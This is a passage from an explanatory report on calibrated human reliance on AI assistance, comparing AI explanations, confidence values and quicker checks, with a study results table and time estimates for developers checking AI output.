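None of these programming studies gave some developers an easier way to check code and others a confidence value for the same code. The closest comparison comes from outside programming. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared explanations with displayed probabilities on two kinds of puzzle. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles of each kind, and 20 students saw each type of support.

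| Support | Accuracy on visual puzzles | Accuracy on logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 53.5–60.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 53.5–60.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | – | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, the types of support didn't differ significantly. On the logic questions, the AI's explanations were significantly better than the other types. They helped people accept right answers and correct wrong ones, although people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. One possible reason for the difference between the tasks is that a reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but has to translate it into shapes to check a visual puzzle.

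The logic result isn't a fair test of confidence values in general, because Cohen and colleagues compared explanations with confidence scores from a model that often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers. They also used different models for the two tasks and didn't measure how much effort checking took, so they can't say which difference mattered.

Buçinca and colleagues' experiment is a less direct comparison because it tested forcing people to think, which doesn't make an answer easier to check. Forcing people to think reduced over-reliance compared with the two ordinary designs combined, while adding the AI's confidence to its explanation made no significant difference to people's decisions.

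Without a direct test, we can use the accept-or-check model to estimate the effect. In the earlier example, the wide confidence score reduced the average time per output from 10.6 minutes to 8.8. Halving the time a check takes, from 5 minutes to 2.5, would reduce the average to 8.1 without any score. Adding the score would then save only another half minute, because the checks it lets the developer skip would take less time.

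This advantage disappears if the quicker check misses too many errors. If it found only 60% instead of 80%, the average would rise to 11.7 minutes, and the developer would be better off with the slower check. A developer who approves a faulty assertion or believes an incomplete explanation could easily miss that many errors, and the assertion experiment suggests she would feel just as confident as before.
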